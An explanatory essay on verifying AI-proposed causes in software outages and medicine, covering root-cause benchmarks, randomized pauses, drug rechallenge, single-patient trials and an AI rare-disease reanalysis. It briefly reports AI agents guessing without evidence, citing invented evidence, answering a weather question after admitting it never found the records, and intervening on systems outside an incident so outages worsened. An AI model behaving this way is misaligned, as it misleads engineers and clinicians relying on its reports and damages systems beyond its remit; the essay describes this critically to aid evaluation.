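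During a real outage, people don't yet know whether the AI's answer is correct, so missing evidence is a warning. The published percentages imply that GPT-5 was right in about 90% of the OnlineBoutique cases where it collected all the required evidence and 54% of those where it did not. On TrainTicket, the figures were about 96% and 49%. Part of this gap probably arises because easy cases are easier both to document and to solve. The engineers at the shop also cannot use these percentages as odds for their own case, because the required evidence concerned the true cause, which they don't know in advance. A weaker model, Qwen3-14B, was right in only about 60% of the OnlineBoutique cases where it had all the required evidence.

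An AI that stops investigating early can often go further. Wang and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.1, first in a simple loop and then inside Codex, a tool built for programming agents. With Codex, the share of TrainTicket investigations with complete evidence rose from 38% to 81%, and the share of correct diagnoses rose from 55% to 67%. But more steps alone do not help. The smallest model in the study, Qwen3-8B, took almost 16 steps per OnlineBoutique case, and 45% of its tool calls repeated earlier ones.

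Failures that raise no error message need the same care. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) describes a company dashboard that shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million. A table of exchange rates has supplied the previous day's rates, which distort the payments, then the revenue table, then the dashboard. The case also includes a planted false lead, a support ticket that blames the dashboard itself. One solver follows the path by inspecting the rates and the payments. Another reads only the dashboard figure and a log, then guesses that the exchange rates are the cause. Both name the right cause, but *DataTrace* counts the second answer as a lucky guess because it covers less than half of the path.

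Seven commercial models found the true cause in 48% of such cases on average, and about 18% of their correct answers were lucky guesses by this definition. The grader accepts only one path per case, so it may have penalised some sound investigations that took another route.

### Warning signs in the AI's reasoning

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* is the largest study of how these investigations go wrong. It covers 48,000 runs by six open models on two sets of failures. The researchers defined 16 kinds of reasoning failure and used GPT-5 to search 3,073 of the investigations for them. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of GPT-5's judgements, with very high agreement.

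Four failures were the clearest signs of a wrong answer. Each went with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in the share of correct answers. In the checkout case, they might look like this:

- **Anchoring:** the AI settles on the backup at once and never examines the release.
- **Arbitrary choice of evidence:** it cites two log entries out of hundreds and gives no reason for choosing them.
- **Failure to update:** it learns that the backup used a different disk and keeps blaming the backup.
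- **Repetition:** it makes the same plan or the same argument again and again without learning anything new.

Two other failures, giving weak evidence and blaming the component that only shows the symptom, were associated with more correct answers. This happened because the study required every model to give three explanations and counted an answer as correct if any of them was right. A model with one good explanation often added two poor ones to fill the list. Weak evidence for an AI's third suggestion is therefore little reason to doubt its first.

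The models in the study ranged from 3 billion to 104 billion parameters. The best of them found the right component and fault within three guesses in 36% of cases on the easier dataset and 9% on the harder one. Current leading models are much stronger, so these failures may be rarer now, but better models alone may not eliminate them. Kim, Yun and Lee (2026) ran all of OpenRCA with five models and sorted the failures of the 1,675 runs into 12 types. According to Gopal and Krishnan, the main types persisted in both weaker and stronger models.

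*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* recommends three checks before anyone ranks or accepts an explanation. The evidence should be enough to support the claim, the events should be in the right order, and the path should fit the map of the system. These checks would catch many bad explanations, but a false claim about the backup could pass all three if the release would have left the same records.

An AI can also restate the symptom as if it were the cause. At the shop, it might say "the checkout is slow because database requests are taking too long". This is true, but the engineers still need to find out what is delaying the requests before they can fix anything.

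An AI that works from written reports may instead find the cause already stated there. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests models on incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub. Engineers wrote these reports after solving the incidents, so Tran and colleagues first removed any sentences that revealed the cause.

### When the records cannot identify the cause

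Low scores may be partly due to flaws in the benchmarks. Whoever injects a fault knows what it was, but the records may not contain enough information for anyone else to work it out. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* makes this objection, citing failures in OpenRCA whose causes may not be identifiable from the evidence supplied. Traversal is a vendor with an interest in how people judge such systems, but the objection is serious. If it is correct, a model may reason well and still score badly because the records are inadequate.

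Gopal and Krishnan tried to separate failures of reasoning from problems with the data. For each case their system had failed, they gave an AI agent the correct answer and asked it to find a chain of recorded evidence leading there. If the agent found one, they classed the failure as a gap in reasoning; otherwise, they attributed it to the data. Two engineers whose job is to run such systems agreed with the agent's classifications.

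Gopal and Krishnan acknowledge that this does not fully answer the objection. An AI that already knows the answer can assemble a chain that nobody would have picked out without knowing it. The audit would still count that case as a gap in reasoning, so it can underestimate how often the problem lies in the data.

Gopal and Krishnan got a better answer from a second experiment. They turned the audits from one deployment into rules for telling faults apart, then gave those rules to their system on another deployment with the same layout but different components. The share of fully correct answers rose from 14.1% to 35.9%. When an AI wrote the rules from just the names of the faults and measurements, the share rose only to 19.2%. The system had to work forward from the records without knowing the answer, so many of the extra cases it got right must have been solvable all along. Nobody knows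 how many of the remaining 64% are solvable.

Newer benchmarks reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues rejected 46 of their 800 candidate cases because the symptoms were unstable or impossible to diagnose, and they kept a case only if their tools could reveal every required fact. Forward labelling, as in OpenRCA 2.0, establishes how the fault spread, but not by itself that someone who saw only the symptom could have ruled out every other path.

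The engineers at the shop can make the same mistake as the auditing agent. Once the AI has told them that the backup caused the problem, they can find a convincing chain of events in the logs from the backup to the checkout. They might have found an equally convincing chain from the release if the AI had named that instead. They should therefore work as hard on the best case for the release as on the case for the backup. Better still, they can give the records to a colleague who hasn't heard the AI's answer.

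### Results from the newest models

Recent models are better at this work but still unreliable. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests them on 59 failures in Kubernetes, a system that runs services across many machines. A model scores zero on an attempt if it misses any of the true causes. Otherwise, its score is the share of the components it named that were true causes. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%.

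Longer investigations were not more accurate. In the May results, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per case and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Models that investigated for too long tended to list coinciding symptoms as causes. A long report from an AI is therefore no sign of a careful diagnosis, and each cause it names needs its own traced path to the symptom.

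Blast Radius Bench, which Edge Delta updated in October 2026, is closer to the checkout case. The model has to name the service that failed first and reconstruct enough of the path to the symptom, and Edge Delta plants a harmless release just as the trouble begins. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 65% of their attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 59%. These differences mean little because the benchmark has only 17 outages, most of them reconstructed from real incidents. Edge Delta considers reversed causality the most revealing error. In this error, the model claims that an affected service caused the failure of the service it depends on.

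GPT-6 Astra's mistakes were also consistent. It attempted each outage three times, solving 11 of them every time and never solving the other 6. Asking it again would therefore not have exposed its errors.

### What a non-engineer can check, and what a complete path leaves open

The shop's manager cannot read disk statistics but can still do part of this work. The manager can ask the AI to set out the path as numbered steps, each with a time, the record that supports it, and what that record would look like if the release were the cause instead. The manager can then check, without any expertise, whether the times are in order, whether any step lacks a record, and whether the supposed cause only restates the symptom. If the AI says a record would look the same either way, the manager can ask for another.

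Someone should also open the cited records outside the AI, because *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* lists inventing evidence as one of its 16 failures. An engineer can do this in a few minutes, starting with the record that best distinguishes the two causes. The manager also needs the engineer to judge other things, such as whether the backup and the checkout share a disk, whether a reading is abnormal for a Tuesday afternoon, and whether the AI has left out an important record.

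Even if every link holds, the path shows only that the backup could have slowed the checkout and that the expected disturbances occurred. The checkout might have been just as slow without the backup, because of the release or a failing disk that was already slow before the backup started. To find out, the engineers would have to pause the backup, or recreate it on a quiet day, and time the checkout.

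## Removing or recreating the suspected cause

If the engineers pause the backup and the checkout returns to one second, they have evidence that they couldn't get from the logs, because the logs only cover the afternoon with the backup running. They can see whether the delay goes away without understanding how the disk, the database and the checkout software interact. Even the shop's manager could do this check by loading the checkout page and counting the seconds.

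Running the test takes expertise, because somebody has to know how to pause the backup without damaging it and how to keep everything else the same.

### Ways to intervene in software

The usual test of a suspect release is to roll it back to the previous version. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put AI agents in charge of running web applications and introduced about sixty faults per run, many of them overlapping. In one run, the checkout service of an online shop received a faulty release, and an agent rolled it back three minutes later. The service recovered within another five minutes and stayed healthy, which is good evidence that the release caused the problem.

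A rollback is a coarse test. It undoes every change in the release at once and usually restarts the program, which can clear stuck connections. If the release changed the database's structure, the old version may not run. Disabling a single component, such as a new feature or the backup job, changes less and so tests a more specific claim.

When the suspected cause is one of many code changes, programmers can search for it by bisection. They test the version halfway between the last good one and the first bad one, keep the half that must contain the fault, and repeat. Six tests are enough to search 64 changes. But one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half, and if each result is right 90% of the time, all six will be right only 53% of the time. If two changes cause harm only in combination, the search finds the later one and misses the earlier. Bisection also can't identify the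 backup as the cause, because the backup isn't a code change. But if even last month's version is slow this afternoon, the engineers have a reason to look outside the code.

Engineers can also recreate the suspected cause, which they call fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. OpenRCA 2.0 used injected faults to create cases with known answers, but engineers can also use them to test a suspicion. At the shop, they could run the backup on a test copy of the system with the old release installed. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) describes ChaosEater, an AI system that plans and runs such experiments. It checks that the target system behaves normally, injects the fault, and then checks that the target system recovers. Without the first check, a test copy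 that was already slow would seem to confirm any suspected cause.

The engineers have to inject the suspected fault, not its consequences. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for injecting symptoms, such as dropped network packets or throttled processors, instead of real defects. If the engineers slowed the test copy's disk, they would learn that a slow disk slows the checkout, which nobody disputed. They need to run the backup itself. Even then, a slow checkout would show only that a backup can cause the delay. If the checkout stayed fast, that might only mean the test copy has a better disk or fewer shoppers.

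### Eight periods at the checkout

A single pause might coincide with a recovery that was coming anyway, so the engineers should repeat the pause. They could run eight ten-minute periods and pause the backup in four of them. The manager can choose the order by shuffling four red cards and four black ones. Before starting, they agree that a period counts as slow if the typical checkout takes more than four seconds, and that they will ignore the first two minutes of each period while waiting requests clear.

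Suppose the checkout is slow in exactly the four periods when the backup runs. The number of ways to choose four periods out of eight is

$\binom{8}{4} = \frac{8!}{4!\,4!} = 70$

If the backup had no effect, the same periods would have been slow whatever order the cards gave. Only one of the 70 equally likely orders would have matched them perfectly, and none would have if some other number of periods had been slow. The probability of a perfect match by chance is therefore at most 1 in 70, or about 1.4%.

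The probability that the backup is the cause also depends on the starting odds, so it isn't simply 98.6%. If a true cause would produce a perfect match 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is at least 0.9 × 70, or 63. With starting odds of 1 to 40, that makes the probability that the backup is the cause, rather than the release, at least 61%. Adding the slow stock report, which has a likelihood ratio of 18, raises it to about 97%.

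An imperfect match is much weaker evidence. If four periods were slow and the backup was running in only three of them, a match at least that close would occur by chance in 17 of the 70 possible orders, or 24% of the time.

The order has to be random. If the engineers paused the backup whenever the checkout was at its worst, the checkout would tend to improve afterwards even if the backup had no effect. If they alternated between running and pausing the backup, another job that ran every twenty minutes could produce the same pattern. The experiment means 40 more minutes of slow checkouts, so a busy shop might pause the backup once to speed them up and run the full test on a quiet evening.

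### Stopping and restarting a drug

Doctors use "dechallenge" for stopping a suspected drug and "rechallenge" for restarting it. Suppose everybody blames a patient's cough on a cold, but an AI blames the patient's blood-pressure tablets, which belong to a class known to cause coughs. If the patient stops the tablets and the cough fades over three weeks, either explanation could still be right, because a cold would usually have cleared up by then too. If the cough returns when the patient restarts the tablets, a cold becomes a much less likely explanation.

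The Naranjo scale, which a group at the University of Toronto published in 1981, combines such evidence into a score. LiverTox, an American government reference on liver injury from drugs, lists the scale's ten questions and the points for each answer. An answer of "do not know" scores 0.

| Question, in simplified form | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
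| Did it begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve after the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused it alone? | −1 | +2 |
| Did a placebo bring it back? | −1 | +1 |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it get worse with a higher dose or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
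| Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means the drug is a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The cough could score 9 if it is a known reaction, began after the first tablet, faded when the drug was stopped, returned when it was restarted, has no other plausible cause, and was heard by a doctor. Without the restart, the score is 7. If the cold also remains a plausible cause, the score falls to 4, which makes the drug only a "possible" cause. The scale gives little weight to prior odds, since a reaction that nobody has reported before loses just one point.

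People using the scale often disagree. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment Tool*, Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011) had seven assessors score the same 40 suspected reactions. Pairs of assessors chose the same category in 43% to 93% of cases. Overall agreement was 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 8 of the 280 verdicts were "definite", even though all the assessors thought some cases were certain, such as fevers with low white-cell counts that recurred with each round of chemotherapy. For liver injury, LiverTox cites a study of 225 cases in which two reviewers' agreement was only 0.17 and the scale missed almost half the true reactions.

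Gallagher and colleagues replaced the Naranjo scale's points with a flowchart, the Liverpool tool. On 40 new cases, agreement between assessors was 0.60 with the flowchart and 0.44 with the Naranjo scale, but the assessors had designed the flowchart themselves.

Questions used to judge whether a drug caused a reaction often go unanswered. Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that four of the ten questions had the answer "unknown" more than 85% of the time. In *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients*, which covers 52 reactions at an Ethiopian hospital, the result of restarting the drug was unknown in about 80% of cases and the result of stopping it in 54%. A "yes" to the question about restarting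 may not mean that anyone restarted the drug, because LiverTox's instructions allow that answer when the link between the drug and the reaction is already well known and a restart would be unethical.

Doctors have good reason to avoid restarting a drug suspected of causing harm. *Correlation versus Causation?*, a study of the painkiller flupirtine, recommends a restart only when a serious disease requires the drug and there is no alternative. Among 226 reports of liver or bile-duct reactions, 14 gave the result of a restart, and the reaction returned or worsened in 13. Most of these patients had restarted the drug without medical supervision. *Atorvastatin-associated liver injury* reports that liver injury returned in 12 of 16 patients who restarted the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, after a median of 11 days, compared with 27 the first time. These figures come from reported cases, and patients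 who restart a drug without trouble may be less likely to appear in such reports.

### Trials in a single patient

A patient can also take part in a randomized test like the one the engineers ran at the checkout. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of 60 people who had given up statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, because of side effects. Each received twelve monthly bottles in random order. Four held a statin, four held identical placebo tablets and four were empty. The patients scored their symptoms daily from 0 to 100 on a phone.

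Symptom scores averaged 16.3 in statin months, 15.4 in placebo months and 8.0 in months without tablets. The patients were right that the tablets made them feel worse, but about 90% of the increase also occurred with placebo. Doctors call this a nocebo effect, where expecting harm produces symptoms. Stopping the tablets did not distinguish the drug's effect from the nocebo effect, because symptoms fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when patients stopped the statin and on 60% of those when they stopped the placebo.

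For these patients, the ordinary test of stopping the drug and restarting it (dechallenge and rechallenge) would have seemed to confirm the wrong cause. Howard and colleagues note that patients tend to stop a drug when they feel worst and restart it when they feel well, so even random changes in symptoms look like an effect of the drug. Six months after the trial, half of the 60 patients were taking statins again.

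The averages do not show what causes any one patient's symptoms. An individual's eight tablet months can be divided into four statin and four placebo months in 70 ways, so the four statin months would be the four worst by chance only once in 70 times. One participant had almost no symptoms all year, and another had intense symptoms whether or not they were taking tablets. Researchers needed the months without tablets to recognise the second pattern. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* describes a similar trial, StatinWISE, in which 200 patients had three two-month periods on a statin and three on placebo, but none without tablets. The trial could therefore distinguish the effect of the statin from that of the placebo, but not the effect of taking a tablet from symptoms that were always there.

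Such trials suit long-lasting conditions, treatments that start and stop working quickly, and effects that are safe to repeat. They cannot test whether a drug caused a patient's only heart attack.

### How an intervention can mislead

Many problems go away on their own, and people then credit whatever they tried last. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured this in teams of AI agents that had failed at web tasks. They reran 536 failures up to three times each without changing anything, and 6.9% of them succeeded. When they reran 54 successful tasks three times each, 39 failed at least once. In one rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer to a question about snowfall in Chicago while admitting they had never found the weather records and had relied on general patterns. Anyone who had edited the system just before that rerun would have thought the edit worked.

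Tian and colleagues guard against this when they score repairs. The faults in their tests end by themselves after four to twelve minutes, so an agent gets credit only if it acts before then and the service recovers and stays healthy. One agent identified the right service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a rejected patch. It rolled the service back only two minutes before the fault was due to end. That left no time for the service to recover in response, so a later recovery would not have shown whether the rollback worked.

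Changing several things at once also makes a result hard to interpret. In the flupirtine study, many patients who improved after stopping the drug may have stopped other painkillers on the same day. Doctors treating tuberculosis face this problem when a patient on several drugs develops liver damage. *Recent advances in antituberculosis drugs and therapeutics* describes the traditional solution, which is to stop the drugs, wait for the liver to recover and restart them one at a time, three to seven days apart. If liver enzymes rise again, doctors blame the drug they added last. This works only if the reaction appears before they add the next drug. With a delay of 11 days, as in the atorvastatin cases, they could easily blame the wrong drug.

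An intervention can also remove the symptom and leave the cause. Clark and colleagues report that in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, repeatedly restarting programs was enough to clear the alert in 8 of 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. In their own tests, agents repaired the system in 68% to 89% of runs when their first diagnosis was right, and in 22% to 62% when it was wrong. Depending on the agent, a working repair was only 1.4 to 3.1 times as likely after a right first diagnosis as after a wrong one. The successes after a wrong diagnosis are partly explained by some agents correcting themselves while trying repairs. A working repair is still weak evidence for the original diagnosis, unless the repair acted on the named cause and nothing else.

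When a problem has two causes, a single intervention can mislead in either direction. Suppose the engineers time the checkout with the backup running or paused, and with the new release in place or rolled back. The checkout times would depend on how the two causes combine.

| What is true | Both present | Backup paused | Release undone | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the backup matters | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
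| Only the release matters | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Each does harm only with the other | 8 | 1 | about 1 | 1 |
| Each adds its own delay | 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Either is enough alone (overdetermination) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Something else is to blame | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Pausing the backup gives the same result whether the backup causes the problem alone or only together with the release. If pausing it changes nothing, three explanations remain, including one in which the backup is still a cause. The engineers can tell all six explanations apart only by testing all four combinations, with and without the backup and with and without the release.

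An effect can also continue after its cause is gone. Clark and colleagues recreated a failure of this kind in a hotel-booking system. They set its programs to abandon a request after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times, sent 3,000 requests a second, and briefly overloaded the processor. So many requests then timed out and retried together that the system stayed overloaded after the processor had recovered. If the shop's checkout retries in the same way, pausing the backup might not help even if the backup started the trouble. The engineers would have to stop the retries and let the system recover before comparing the checkout with and without the backup.

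### AI agents that test their own diagnoses

AI systems can now run some of these tests themselves. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system that investigates why a team of AI agents failed at a task. It picks a step that may have gone wrong, rewrites the instruction or plan at that step, and reruns the task from there with everything earlier unchanged. It does this three times for each suspected step. Ma and colleagues count the diagnosis as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the new instruction at least twice but make little or no progress.

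Across 234 such tests on three sets of tasks, 21% validated the diagnosis, 20% refuted it and 7% partly supported it. The other 53% were inconclusive, often because the agents had not carried out the change. In one case, the system told a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. The task failed again, but this was not evidence against the diagnosis because the change had not been tested. After Ma and colleagues gave the agent a scrolling tool and better handling of PDF files, the system solved that case and two others. The engineers at the shop should likewise confirm that the backup stopped before concluding that pausing it had no effect.

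Ma and colleagues also found that several different changes could each make the same failed task succeed, so a successful repair does not show that the repaired step was the only thing wrong.

Luan and colleagues' system also replays a failed run up to a chosen step and then intervenes. When it chose the step at random, it repaired 3.7% of the 536 failures. When it chose a step with visible signs of trouble and gave advice suited to those signs, it repaired 20.2%. Lucky reruns can't explain a difference this large, but the experiment cannot separate the benefit of choosing the right step from that of the advice. An AI that reports a successful test of its own diagnosis should report how often the problem goes away after a change to the suspected cause and how often it goes away after an irrelevant change.

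Letting an AI intervene in a live system is riskier. In *SRE-Marathon*, one agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna aimed 35% of its interventions at parts of the system outside the incident. With Kimi K2.5, four of the ten methods left users with 24% to 50% more slow or failed requests than doing nothing, though the same four reduced the damage when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. The faults came much faster than in normal operation, but the results are still a good reason to have the AI propose a test and an engineer approve it.

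### When to act on an unverified claim

Sometimes the quickest way to check a claim is to act as if it were true. Suppose pausing the backup takes one minute and the engineers would otherwise spend 30 more minutes investigating. If the backup is the cause, pausing it saves those 30 minutes, so the pause is worth trying whenever the probability that the backup is the cause is above 1 in 30. The starting odds of 1 to 40 are slightly too low to justify it. After the slow stock report, the probability is 31%, and pausing the backup first saves about eight minutes on average. The engineers can do this while still thinking the AI is probably wrong.

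The test is harder to justify if it does damage or cannot be undone. The shop's last nightly backup failed, so cancelling this one would leave the shop without a recent copy of its orders, whereas a short pause would add little risk. Rolling back the release might take twenty minutes and remove a security fix. Stopping a drug can also be risky, because a patient who wrongly blames a statin for a symptom may go without its protection for years.

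Before acting, the engineers should save the logs and record the system's state, because a restart can erase the evidence they'll need if the action doesn't help. They should also write down what result would count against the claim and how long they will wait for it. A doctor who suspects a hidden tumour rarely has such an easy, reversible option, and usually needs a biopsy or another independent test before treating it.

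## Confirming an unexpected diagnosis with an independent test

When doctors can't remove a suspected cause, such as a genetic mutation, to see whether the patient gets better, they can use a laboratory test, scan or biopsy to decide whether to accept the AI's diagnosis. The test is independent if its result would have been the same whatever the AI had said. Asking the AI to reread the same records doesn't meet this condition, and asking a doctor who has just read the AI's argument meets it only in part.

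An AI's diagnosis is easy to check when doctors already know the answer. WRVO (2026) describes a case in which an OpenAI model suggested lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, based on the records of an emergency patient in Boston. The hospital had treated the patient before the experiment, so the researchers could compare the model's answer with what doctors had found, and it was correct. When a patient's illness is still unexplained, confirming the model's diagnosis requires new evidence.

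### From a candidate gene to a diagnosis

In June 2026 the journal NEJM AI published a study by Jaech and colleagues from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI. They used OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, a model that searches the scientific literature, to reanalyse 376 rare-disease cases that specialists had failed to solve. Such cases are worth reopening because researchers keep linking new genes to diseases, so doctors may now be able to make a diagnosis from a genome they couldn't interpret five years ago.

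In OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), the model received a file without the patient's name that listed their symptoms in a standard vocabulary, their age and gender, and sometimes a doctor's notes. The file also contained a table of the patient's genetic variants, the places where their DNA differs from a reference genome. For each variant, the table gave its rarity, its predicted effect on the gene's protein, its classification in the public database ClinVar, and the quality of the reading in each family member. Most files covered the child and both biological parents.

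The model had to propose the most plausible genetic explanation and justify it by connecting the symptoms, the pattern of inheritance, the evidence about the variant and the published research. Reviewers could then look for a weak step in the written justification, such as a paper that describes a different variant, instead of having to reconstruct the argument from a gene name alone.

At least two members of the team then reviewed each candidate and settled disagreements by consensus. They used the ACMG/AMP criteria, which two American professional bodies for medical genetics and molecular pathology wrote for clinical laboratories. The criteria assign a strength to each type of evidence and combine the evidence into one of five verdicts: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain, likely benign or benign. For example, there is very strong evidence against a variant if it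 stops a gene from producing its protein and doctors already know that losing this protein causes disease. If testing also shows that neither parent carries the variant, the verdict is "pathogenic". A variant stays "uncertain" if the only evidence is that it is rare and that software predicts it to be harmful. "Likely" means a certainty above 90%, so an occasional diagnosis that passes could still be wrong.

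A candidate counted as a diagnosis only if the variant was pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a laboratory certified under US federal rules had confirmed it, and the clinical team had returned the result to the family.

The laboratory's result is the most independent part of this procedure, but it shows only that the patient has the variant. Everybody carries many rare variants, and a search through thousands of them will usually turn up one that looks suspicious, so finding one doesn't show that it caused the illness. The ACMG/AMP review assesses whether it did, using evidence from earlier patients, family members and experiments. Most of that evidence existed before the AI saw the file, but the reviewers could see the AI's argument when they weighed the evidence.

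### Eighteen diagnoses in 376 cases

The researchers first refined the procedure on patients with known diagnoses, running the model twice on each. It named the correct gene and variant both times in 48 of 51 cases of various rare diseases (94%), and the correct diagnosis both times in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases (79%). In a third set of 15 cases, sequenced by a method that reads longer stretches of DNA, it always named the right gene but found both harmful versions of it in only 12. These scores may overstate the model's accuracy, because the team used the same cases to improve its instructions to the model.

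The unsolved cases came from four groups of patients.

| Group | Cases diagnosed | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10 of 100 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 4 of 61 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 2 of 200 | 1.0% |
| All four groups | 18 of 376 | 4.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 2.9% to 7.5%. For early psychosis, with only 15 patients, it runs from about 2% to 40%, so that group's higher rate is weak evidence of a real difference.

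The difference between the two sets of cases can explain the drop from 94% to 4.8% without any decline in the model's ability. Every solved case had a genetic answer that somebody had already found. Many of the unsolved cases, particularly the sudden deaths, may have no single-gene cause, and earlier specialists had already removed the easier ones. Because the sets differ in this way, the 94% is little help in deciding whether to believe the model when it names a gene in an unsolved case.

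OpenAI describes 7 of the 18 diagnoses as rediscoveries, meaning that someone outside the research team had already made them but they were missing from the records the team reviewed. Spichak (2026), in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*, reports 18 diagnoses in previously unresolved cases without separating the seven, and ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) describes all 18 as cases that had stumped doctors for years. Without the rediscoveries, the yield is 11 in 376, or 2.9%, which better reflects how many diagnoses were new. But the seven are arguably the strongest evidence among the 18 that the model's leads can be right, because other people had reached the same diagnoses without its help.

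The known diagnoses used to score an AI can also be incomplete. Catherine Brownstein, one of the study's lead researchers, told Spichak that in a set of 20 solved cases the model seemed to get one wrong. When the team looked again, it found that the model had flagged a second diagnosis that the clinicians had missed. Disagreements are therefore worth rechecking. But rechecking only disagreements can only raise the AI's score, so a team should also recheck some cases where the AI and the clinicians agreed, in case both were wrong.

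### A deletion missing from the input

In one of the early-psychosis cases, the model proposed a genetic deletion that its input did not list. The variant table contained a run of low-quality readings on chromosome 22. The model connected these with the child's heart, immune, developmental and mental health problems, and proposed that one copy of the chromosome was missing a stretch at 22q11.2, a deletion that causes DiGeorge syndrome. A missing stretch can produce poor readings because the sequencing machine detects only half the usual amount of DNA there. A reviewer might well have ignored the readings, since the obvious explanation was poor sequencing. Follow-up genome sequencing confirmed the deletion.

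Sequencing was a good test because it could easily have shown two intact copies of the chromosome, which would have ruled out the model's diagnosis however well it fitted the symptoms. Once it showed the deletion, doctors could rely on decades of research linking that deletion to this combination of problems. The link to psychosis is less certain in any one patient, because most people with the deletion never develop psychosis. Sequencing therefore can't show that this child would have stayed well without the deletion.

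One success also does not establish a success rate. The researchers did not systematically evaluate structural variants, the class of large changes that includes this deletion, so nobody knows how many other deletions the model missed or how often it would mistake ordinary noise for a deletion.

The model also sometimes named two genes, although the researchers had asked for a single-gene cause. In one patient, variants in LAMA2 and FOXP1 together helped explain both the muscle and developmental symptoms. A reviewer who confirmed only the first gene would have left some of them unexplained.

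No independent test has confirmed the model's explanation for a case of vitiligo, a disease in which the skin loses its pigment. The patient was in the neurodevelopmental group and had a small deletion in S1PR1, a gene for a receptor that helps direct immune cells. Under the model's explanation, the deletion, which removes 11 amino acids from the receptor, could both reduce pigment production and help immune cells persist in the skin.

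Whether the S1PR1 deletion does any harm is uncertain, and resequencing the gene wouldn't settle that. Doctors had known the effects of the 22q11.2 deletion for years, but the link between S1PR1 and vitiligo is new. Evidence for the link could come from other vitiligo patients with similar variants, or from pigment cells that behave abnormally when given the deletion. Healthy relatives who carry the deletion would be evidence against it. Spichak says the team has begun studying whether the variant causes vitiligo. OpenAI lists the idea separately from the 18 diagnoses.

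Some diagnoses fall between these two cases. A patient called Kyra began to lose muscle strength at 9, needed a ventilator and a wheelchair by 13, and learned the cause at 27. The team traced her illness, a form of myofibrillar myopathy, to a variant in the gene HSPB8. OpenAI reports that damaging variants in HSPB8 and another gene did not perfectly match the best-known disorders of those genes, which may mean that the disorders vary more than doctors thought. Such variation is plausible for diseases with so few known patients, but it also makes a wrong match harder to rule out. Kyra's disease has no cure, so doctors cannot further confirm the diagnosis by seeing whether a treatment works.

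### False leads and visible confidence

The researchers did not measure how much work the model's wrong suggestions caused. A list of 18 correct leads is much less useful if reviewers have to find them among hundreds of false ones. If the model had named a candidate in every case, 358 cases would have ended without a diagnosis, or about 20 for each success. If two reviewers had each spent half an hour on every case, they would have worked a combined 21 hours or so per diagnosis. That might still be worthwhile after years of failed investigation, but a hospital would want to know the real number before adopting the method.

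ABC News reports that the AI helped specialists review each case in about six to ten minutes. That time doesn't include confirming the diagnosis. The researchers did not measure time saved, cost, clinicians' effort or changes in patients' care.

*Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* describes how an earlier European project used ordinary software to search 4,411 undiagnosed cases for known harmful variants. The search returned an average of 1.45 variants per case, about 6,400 in all, which experts evaluated first in bulk and then case by case. They solved 120 cases (2.7%), or one for roughly every 53 variants. The project's yield isn't directly comparable with the OpenAI study's because the patients differed, but the OpenAI study lacks this kind of workload count.

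Reviewers could reduce the workload by starting with the candidates in which the model was most confident. In the solved cases, the model's confidence averaged 85.6 when it was consistently correct and 42.1 when it was wrong or the answer was unknown. The researchers used the lower score from repeated runs. The scores are somewhat informative, but they aren't calibrated probabilities, so a score of 85 doesn't mean an 85% chance of being right. The averages also don't show how many wrong answers had high scores. A high score should be less reassuring in unsolved cases, where correct answers are much rarer.

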